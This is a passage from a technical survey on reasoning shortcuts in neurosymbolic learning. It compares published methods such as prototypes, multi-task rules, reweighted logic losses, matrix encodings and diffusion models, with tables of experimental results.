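The last two triplets together exclude all six labellings that merge digits. No triplet excludes any of the permutations ($k=1,3,7,9$), because for these values of $k$, $ke$ is a multiple of 10 only if $e$ is 0.

The same limit holds for any rule when all the true combinations occur in the data. A labelling that gives each digit a different label also maps different combinations to different combinations. If it maps every true combination to a true one, no true ones are left over, so every false combination must map to a false one. False examples can therefore reveal when digits have been merged, but they cannot identify which digit is which when a permutation satisfies the rule.

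### A test with true and false examples

Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, trained DeepProbLog on both examples that satisfy a logical rule and examples that violate it. Their program, NeSySy, generates random rules and matching data. In the main comparison, the network had to infer ten hidden true-or-false values from 20 real numbers. The only label was whether those values satisfied the rule. A plain network with the same architecture predicted that label directly.

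The rules consisted of clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, which excludes an eighth of all combinations. About 77% of random combinations satisfy a rule with two clauses, compared with about 7% for 20 clauses, which is close to the share for the triplet rule, and about 0.5% for 40. DeepProbLog and the plain network performed similarly at both extremes, but DeepProbLog did better in between. Its advantage was largest with small networks and mostly disappeared when the plain network had more layers. When Buleshnyi and colleagues made the relation between inputs and hidden values more complicated, the plain network got worse while DeepProbLog hardly changed.

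These scores measure how well each system predicted whether the rule held, so they are weak evidence about collapse. They are no evidence against permutations, because a network with permuted symbols can predict every label correctly. NeSySy also generates the hidden values, so a further experiment could measure how well each system predicts them.

### Prototypes

A few labelled images have more influence if they define the classes themselves. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with prototypes. The network turns each image into a list of features $f(x)$, and the prototype $c_d$ of digit $d$ is the average of the features of its labelled images. The probability of a digit depends on how close the image is to each prototype:

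$$p(d\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert f(x)-c_d\rVert^2}}{\sum_{d'}e^{-\lVert f(x)-c_{d'}\rVert^2}}$$

Training recomputes the prototypes as the features change and applies the rule loss to the unlabelled images. If a class has several labelled images, some form its prototype and the network is trained to classify the rest. If each class has only one labelled image, none remain to classify, so the labels affect training only through the prototypes.

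This should make collapse harder because the network cannot adjust the biases of its last layer freely. Expanding the square shows that the formula is equivalent to an ordinary last layer with weights $2c_d$ and biases $-\lVert c_d\rVert^2$. The network therefore cannot predict 0 for every image by changing only the ten biases. If it gave every image the same features, the prototypes would coincide and every digit would get 10%. To predict 0 for everything, it would have to place the unlabelled 3s near the labelled 0 and away from the labelled 3, although they look like the labelled 3.

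Andolfi and Giunchiglia explain the benefit differently. They show that each update to an image's features depends on both the rule and how close those features are to the prototypes, and argue that standard networks lack this property. But the same formula holds for an ordinary softmax layer if its weight vectors replace the prototypes. The more important difference is therefore probably that labelled images determine the prototypes.

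They tested the method on three tasks from rsbench. The first two, MNIST-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic, had one labelled image per class, for a total of ten and nine images respectively. For comparison, they pre-trained ordinary networks on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies. The table gives F1 scores on the digits, or on the shapes and colours.

| Task and system | No labels | Pre-training on labelled images | Prototypes |
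|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, semantic loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic, semantic loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototypes clearly helped beyond what the labels achieved alone. With prototypes, the collapse score fell from about 0.7 to 0, whereas the pre-trained networks still merged digits and varied widely between runs. On Kand-Logic, where all examples of a shape or colour look much alike, pre-training did almost as well as prototypes, so most of the gain came from the labels.

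Andolfi and Giunchiglia also repeated the older approach of labelling every 4 and 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd. With those labels alone, DeepProbLog's F1 score was 0.01, so low that it can hardly have learned even the two labelled digits. Adding both entropy and reconstruction raised the score to 0.98, but the semantic loss reached only 0.35 with the same additions. Ten well-chosen labels thus did at least as well as thousands for two digits, though the two sets differ in which digits they cover as well as in size. The ten labels cover every digit, so they rule out wrong labellings that labels for 4 and 9 may allow.

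The method works much better when every class has labelled images. If a class has none, the method places its prototype at random around the average of the known prototypes, usually no farther away than the most distant of them. This requires labels for at least two classes. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one unlabelled class and to 0.42 with two.

According to a theorem given with the method, labelling one image per class reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labelling every image. The theorem assumes that the images of each class already lie closest to a single prototype, even if it is the wrong one. The network has then already grouped the images correctly, and the labels are needed only to match each group to its class. None of the published tests uses the triplets, where the rule alone could determine this matching.

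### A second task

A second rule about the same symbols can replace labels for those symbols. Marconato and colleagues' overview explains that training on several tasks at once amounts to training on a single rule that combines them, so a wrong labelling remains possible only if it satisfies every task. Some combinations of tasks work much better than others.

They illustrate this with the two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, which 60 labellings of the four digits satisfy. If the network must also predict whether the first digit in each sum is greater than the second, the labels for 4 and 5 must add up to 9 with the first no greater than the second, which leaves five possibilities. The labels for 3 and 2 must add up to 5 with the first greater than the second, which leaves three, so 15 labellings fit both sums. In one of the wrong ones, 4 is labelled 3, 5 is labelled 6, 3 is labelled 4 and 2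 is labelled 1.

The product is more informative, because two numbers that add up to 9 and multiply to 20 must be 4 and 5. Four labellings still satisfy both the sums and the products, since a network can swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, or both, without changing any sum or product. Marconato and colleagues count only the correct labelling because they overlook the order of the digits. Training on all three tasks leaves only the correct labelling, because the comparison fixes the order.

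| Labels for the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum and comparison | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product and comparison | 1 |

Training on both sums and products also worked well on a digit data set that omitted some of the possible pairs. DeepProbLog's F1 score on the digits, out of 100, was 0 with sums alone, 37.6 with products alone and 99.8 with both.

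The ranking changes when the results are images too. For example, the network might be trained on both the ordinary triplets and triplets such as 2, 3 and 6, where the third digit is the product of the first two. Labelling every image 0 satisfies both rules, because 0 × 0 = 0, so the second task does not prevent collapse. A comparison task prevents it because a network that labels both images 0 cannot satisfy the rule that the first digit is greater.

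On addition modulo 10, adding a second task with products modulo 10 excludes the three wrong permutations but leaves three labellings that merge digits, which is the opposite of the effect of false examples. A labelling that multiplies every digit by $k$ satisfies the product rule only if $k^2$ and $k$ have the same last digit, which holds for 0, 1, 5 and 6. Combining the products with false examples or an entropy term leaves only the correct labelling.

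The main drawback is that someone has to find a second task that rules out the relevant mistakes and supply labels for it. Marconato and colleagues suggest generating candidate tasks automatically and counting the shortcuts that remain with each, but the count requires knowing which true combinations occur in the data. Their summary lists no tests of multi-task training outside the digit-sum tasks.

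Sometimes adding a condition to the rule is enough. In the driving example, the condition could be that a red and a green light cannot both be on. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian then breaks the rule if the pedestrian stands in front of a green light. This works only if the training data contain such scenes. The addition task has no similar fix, because changing the rule would change what the sum means.

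### Where labels for the symbols fail

Labels for the symbols have been least successful on the driving task BDD-OIA. Marconato and colleagues list both ordinary labels and prototypes as preventing all shortcuts on the digit and visual-logic tasks, but not on this one. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 driving scenes there, each with 21 yes-or-no answers, or 2,646 answers in all. DeepProbLog's F1 score on the symbols rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The collapse score fell further, from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network used many more of the available symbol values but still got most of them wrong. (The earlier experiments in which labels raised this score from 39.4 to 60.5 out of 100 started from a very different baseline, so the two results are not directly comparable.)

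One reason is that 21 yes-or-no symbols have about two million combinations, and a flexible network that processes the whole scene at once could fit the labels on the combinations it has seen and still be wrong on others. In the worst case, excluding all shortcuts would require labels for every combination. A digit classifier avoids this problem because it processes each image separately, so what it learns from a labelled 3 applies whatever the other digits are. Doing the same for a street scene requires first separating the pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and an object detector that does this makes its own mistakes.

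Another problem with prototypes is that scenes with the same symbol may look different. Two streets with a pedestrian may differ in almost everything else, so the average of their features may not help much in recognizing a pedestrian in a new scene.

Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, could supply labels much more cheaply than people. Marconato and colleagues warn that this can introduce a lot of noise, citing 2025 work in which such models misidentified even basic visual concepts. Models have improved quickly since, so anyone who relies on them should measure their error rate on the symbols in question.

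Random label errors are the less serious kind. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on sum labels after replacing some of them with random numbers from 0 to 18. With 60% of the training labels random, it still predicted 92.9% of clean test sums correctly, compared with 52.7% for a conventional network. With 80% random, its accuracy fell to 46.4%, but a version whose program modelled the noise reached 73.2% and estimated the share of random labels at 0.803.

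The rule can also help filter labels from a foundation model. On the triplets, one wrong digit always makes the sum incorrect. If a model labels 90% of the images correctly and its errors are independent and evenly spread, about 73% of the triplets will have labels that satisfy the rule, and more than 99% of those will be entirely correct. Systematic errors are harder to catch. If the model confuses pedestrians with red lights, its labels satisfy the driving rule as well as the correct ones do, and training on them would teach the network the shortcut the labels were meant to prevent.

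## Changing the logical loss itself

The methods in the previous four sections keep the rule loss and add to it. Other researchers think part of the problem comes from how a rule is translated into a loss, so they change the translation instead. Most of their work concerns rules of the form "if A then B", which a network can satisfy by never predicting A.

### The gradient of an implication

The standard test hides the labels of one digit. The network gets labelled images of every digit except 6, unlabelled images of 6s, and the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9 (A), then the upright image is a 6 (B). Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the network gives to A and B. The rule fails only when A is true and B is false, so the rule probability is

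$$R = 1-a(1-b)=1-a+ab$$

As on the triplets, the gradient on each score is the probability given the rule minus the current probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log R}{\partial s_A}=-\frac{a(1-a)(1-b)}{R},\qquad \frac{\partial \log R}{\partial s_B}=\frac{a\,b\,(1-b)}{R}$$

The push down on A is $(1-a)/b$ times the push up on B, so the downward push is stronger whenever $a+b$ is less than 1. Fuzzy logic can make the two pushes even more unequal. One common version gives the implication a truth value of $\max(1-a,\,b)$, so the gradient acts only on the larger term. The table shows both pushes, with the negative logarithm of the truth value as the loss in each case.

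| $a$ | $b$ | Semantic loss: A | Semantic loss: B | Fuzzy version: A | Fuzzy version: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.41 | +0.08 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.82 | +0.08 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.08 | +0.41 | 0 | +0.50 |

The third row is the realistic case for the hidden digit. The network learns what a 9 looks like from labelled 9s, so it gives an upside-down 6 a fairly high probability of being a 9. But no labelled image is a 6, so ordinary training lowers the score for 6 everywhere. The semantic loss then pushes the correct high probability of 9 down ten times as hard as it pushes the low probability of 6 up.

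### Ignoring examples that the rule does not concern

He, Dai and Li (2022) call this tendency implication bias in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. They define a loss as having this bias if raising a small $a$ can lower the truth value of the implication, and they show that the usual fuzzy versions all have it. The semantic loss has it too, because the rule probability above is the same as the most popular fuzzy implication, $1-a+ab$.

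The toy example has four clusters of points, each with its own colour and shape, labels for the shapes only, and the single rule "if blue, then circle". The network started out predicting the colours correctly but learned never to predict blue. Most points are neither blue nor circular, and each one pushes the network slightly away from predicting blue. Their combined effect outweighs that of the points the rule is about.

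He and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of examples whose rule loss is already small. One version drops every example whose loss is below a threshold, another squares each loss, and a third squares only the small ones. They tested these versions on sums such as 1 + 5 = 06, replacing each of the four digits with a photograph from one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With one labelled photograph per class, the squared and threshold versions both reached 86% accuracy, compared with 68% for the semantic loss and 19% for the ordinary fuzzy loss.

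He and colleagues gave the threshold version the same overall weight as the fuzzy loss. Because it averages over fewer examples, each remaining example has more influence, which could have explained its advantage. But squaring worked equally well and at most doubles the gradient of any example, so their explanation still holds. The benefit depends heavily on the rules. On CIFAR-100, where the rules only specify each class's broader category, the best version reached 23.6% with one label per class, compared with 23.0% for training without rules.

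After reweighting, the push on A for any single example is still $(1-a)/b$ times the push on B, and a network that never predicts A still has a loss of zero.

### Learning which half of the rule to satisfy

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, change the balance within each example. "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", and they give each half a cost, $S_{\neg A}$ and $S_B$, that is zero when that half holds. The cost of the rule is

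$$\min_{0\le\tau\le1}\;\tau\,S_{\neg A}+(1-\tau)\,S_B$$

Training adjusts the weight $\tau$ by gradient descent along with the network, starting from one half.

They illustrate the advantage with a number $v$ that must satisfy either $v^2\le-1$, which is impossible, or $3v\ge2$. At $v=0$ the first condition is closer to holding, with a cost of 1 compared with 2 for the second. A loss that takes the smaller cost depends only on the first condition there, and the slope of that cost is zero, so $v$ never moves. If the loss instead gives each cost half weight, the slope of the second cost moves $v$ upwards until the second condition holds.

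Something similar plausibly happens with the hidden digit. The semantic loss stops training B as $a$ approaches zero, whereas a weight that starts at one half keeps training B to some extent whatever $a$ is. The labelled 9s also penalize the network for denying A, which should shift the weight towards B. Li and colleagues also square the rule's loss and scale it by its average over the batch. This removes the need to choose a weight for the rule and, like the squared loss of He and colleagues, makes small violations count for little.

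On MNIST, their method classified 97.7% of the 6s correctly without any labelled 6s. The semantic loss, DeepProbLog and DL2 (another method for turning logic into a loss) all scored 0%. On USPS, a set of digits scanned from American mail, the network trained on MNIST classified 80.2% of all digits correctly, close to the 82.1% of a network trained with every label.

DL2's result shows how a network can evade the rule. The network stopped reading 91.3% of the upside-down 6s as 9s, yet its accuracy over all digits was 89.3%. Since 6s make up 9.6% of the test images and 9s make up 10.1%, it must still have recognised at least 89% of the real 9s. So it had learned to tell an upside-down 6 from a 9, which is arguably harder than learning what a 6 looks like.

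The gains on the other three tasks were smaller when measured against the best competing rule-based loss:

| Task | Labels only | Best other rule-based loss | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten formulas, 2% labelled (accuracy, %) | 57.4 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| Handwritten formulas, 5% labelled (accuracy, %) | 75.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| Shortest paths in a graph (squared error) | 8.90 | 9.11 | 7.09 |
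| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 (accuracy, %) | 46.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet100 (accuracy, %) | 36.2 | 42.4 | 51.4 |

On CIFAR-100, the labels-only network used a different optimiser from the others, so the third column is the fairer comparison.

Li and colleagues prove that, once the weights have converged, the loss for "not A, or B" is the smaller of the losses for "not A" and "B". It is therefore zero for a network that never predicts A. Their method makes training less likely to reach this shortcut but does not raise the shortcut's loss.

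### Rules as matrices

A third approach evaluates the rule by matrix arithmetic. Takemura and Inoue, in *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision*, set out the encoding in 2024. Each forbidden combination becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a column for every statement and another for its negation. For the hidden digit, the row marks "the rotated image is a 9" and "the upright image is not a 6". The method adds up how false the marked statements are, here $(1-a)+b$, caps the total at 1 and subtracts it from 1. The result is the degree of violation:

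$$h=\max(0,\;a-b)$$

Their 2026 paper, which tests the method against shortcuts, uses $-\log(1-h)$ as the loss. This is another standard fuzzy implication, named after Łukasiewicz. The table lists the paper's results for the hidden 6 beside those of Li and colleagues. NeurASP connects a network to an answer set solver, and DeepStochLog expresses rules as a grammar with probabilities.

| Method | 6s read correctly, Li and colleagues (%) | 6s read correctly, Takemura and Inoue (%) | Upside-down 6s not read as 9, Takemura and Inoue (%) |
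|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| Semantic loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| NeurASP | – | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | – | 7.8 | 99.6 |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 97.7 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| Matrix method | – | 92.3 | 77.7 |
| DeepStochLog | – | 97.7 | 35.0 |

Over all ten digits, the matrix method reached 96.7% and DeepStochLog 97.0%.

Li and colleagues reported 97.7% for their method, but Takemura and Inoue's later paper reported 0% for it. The difference may be due to training length. Takemura and Inoue trained every system for five passes over 10,000 examples, or about 1,600 updates. Li and colleagues made 60 passes, which is about 28,000 updates if each pass covered all of MNIST.

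### Does explicit grounding explain the gain?

Takemura and Inoue attribute their result to explicit grounding, meaning that each entry in the matrix corresponds to a specific statement about one image. They argue that the matrix method forces near-binary values, so the network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. However, the formula requires neither near-binary values nor classification, because the violation is zero whenever $a\le b$. A network that gives both statements 30% has no loss, and neither does one that gives both 0%.

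The same definite labellings have zero loss whichever logic system is used. For example, reading upside-down 6s as 4s and upright 6s as 5s satisfies the rule under any exact encoding. The gain must therefore come from how the logic system affects the course of training.

The gradients suggest how. With $a$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0.01, the matrix loss and the semantic loss push the two scores almost identically. But once $a$ falls to 0.1, the matrix loss raises the score for 6 about ten times as fast as the semantic loss does. The matrix loss also stops pushing $a$ down as soon as $a$ is no larger than $b$. No experiment isolates this effect. Takemura and Inoue compared several fuzzy versions within one system, but on ordinary sum-label addition, where the product version scored highest, with 91.7% against 88.5% for the matrix method.

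Their other results fit an explanation based on optimisation better than one based on grounding. NeurASP grounds its statements explicitly and still learned no 6s, while DeepStochLog, which they class with the probabilistic systems, did best. They acknowledge both facts and conclude that grounding and continuous optimisation each contribute. When they hid the 9s instead, the matrix method recognised 65.6% of them and DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%. On sums modulo 9 with 25,600 examples, the matrix method classified 63.5% of digits correctly and DeepProbLog 89.5%.

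MNIST-Half is the clearest test, because its four training sums allow exactly two wrong labellings. Both are right for 0 and 1 and wrong for 2, 3 and 4, which gives an accuracy of about 41%. The matrix method averaged 41.1% over ten runs. A single correct run would have raised that average by almost six points, so the method evidently learned a shortcut every time.

Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct labelling. The matrix method then rose to 68.3%, and to 99.5% with two more sums, while DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout. A reasoning shortcut cannot explain the 0.2%, because any labelling that fits the sums identifies 0 and 1 correctly. DeepProbLog must have failed to learn the task at all, although in the BEARS experiments it predicted at least 90% of the MNIST-Half sums correctly.

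The DeepProbLog comparison on the hidden 6 is doubtful too. The program in the paper's appendix takes one upright image and one rotated image, and attaches the known label to the upright one. If that label is never 6, the program is satisfied only when the network does not classify the rotated image as a 9, so the program itself would cause a score of 0%. The appendix prints only partial programs, and the full one may differ. NeurASP's program does encode the intended rule, so its failure is more informative.

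### What independent outputs cannot express

All these changes concern the truth value of a rule. Van Krieken and colleagues object to an earlier step, in which the system multiplies separate probabilities as if the symbols were independent given the input. They prove that independent outputs reach zero semantic loss only if the network is certain about enough symbols to guarantee that the rule holds, whatever the values of the others.

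For a traffic light whose red and green lamps cannot both be on, the network must be certain that red is off or certain that green is off. It cannot express "one of the two is on, but I don't know which". For the sum-label task the condition is stricter, because no single digit guarantees the sum. The zero-loss solutions for a given pair of images are then isolated points, and every path between them passes through a higher loss. If the network could assign any probabilities to whole combinations, the loss would be convex in those probabilities, with no such barriers. (It would still not be convex in the network's weights.)

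Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires replied with the traffic-light experiment described earlier, in which independent networks learned both lamps once the data included violations. They also pointed out that DeepProbLog is a complete programming language and can represent any distribution. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) responded in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that a programmer can add hidden variables that link the symbols, but the programs in standard benchmarks contain none. They added that the traffic-light task with violations has no shortcuts, so it cannot show what happens when shortcuts exist.

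In the paper's own example, two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the digits differ. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout leaves every label correct. A classifier with independent outputs, trained 20 times on data containing both labels, learned to predict the label every time, but in 11 of the runs it learned the swapped digits with high confidence.

Nothing in the data favours either solution, so when the images differ, a network that reflected this uncertainty would give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. Independent outputs cannot do this, because giving each digit a probability of 0.5 puts 0.25 on each of the four combinations and leaves both labels equally likely. The network can predict the label better than chance only by favouring one solution.

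Allowing joint outputs is not enough either, because the winner-take-all effect still drives the usual loss towards one answer. van Krieken and colleagues used a single softmax over the four combinations and also changed the loss, to

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_y|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_y}\log p(c\mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{C}_y$ is the set of combinations that fit label $y$. This is lowest when all of them are equally probable. The network then predicted the label correctly and split its probability evenly between the two valid combinations.

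The new loss suits this task unusually well, because the combinations that fit a label are exactly those the two labellings produce. It would be harmful on the full sum-label task. A sum of 8 has nine fitting pairs, and the loss would train the network to assign each a probability of one ninth, even though the data as a whole determine every digit.

### Diffusion models

A softmax over whole combinations also becomes impractical as the number of symbols grows, since 21 yes-or-no symbols need about two million outputs. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) uses masked diffusion instead. In training, a fixed process hides more and more of the symbols, and the network learns to fill them back in. To make a prediction, the network starts with every symbol hidden and reveals them over several steps. It treats the symbols as independent within each step, but later steps depend on what earlier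 ones revealed.

An example with two images of different digits shows why this is enough. At first the network gives each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1. If it reveals the first digit and draws a 0, it takes that 0 as input in the next step and assigns probability 1 to the second digit being 1. Over many draws, (0, 1) and (1, 0) each come up half the time, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) never come up. If the network revealed both digits in one step, the old problem would return.

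Marconato and colleagues report that the diffusion model matches or beats a BEARS ensemble, both in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and in how many symbols it gets right on unfamiliar data. BEARS avoids the independence assumption by averaging several independent networks, whereas the diffusion model needs only one.

Like BEARS, the diffusion model reveals reasoning shortcuts without removing them. In the two-digit task, an aware network still cannot determine which image shows the 0. On the triplets, it would divide its probability between reading 3, 5 and 8 as 3 + 5 = 8 and reading them as 0 + 0 = 0. Someone who saw that uncertainty would know to label an image or add an entropy term, but that label or term would still have to determine which reading the network learns.
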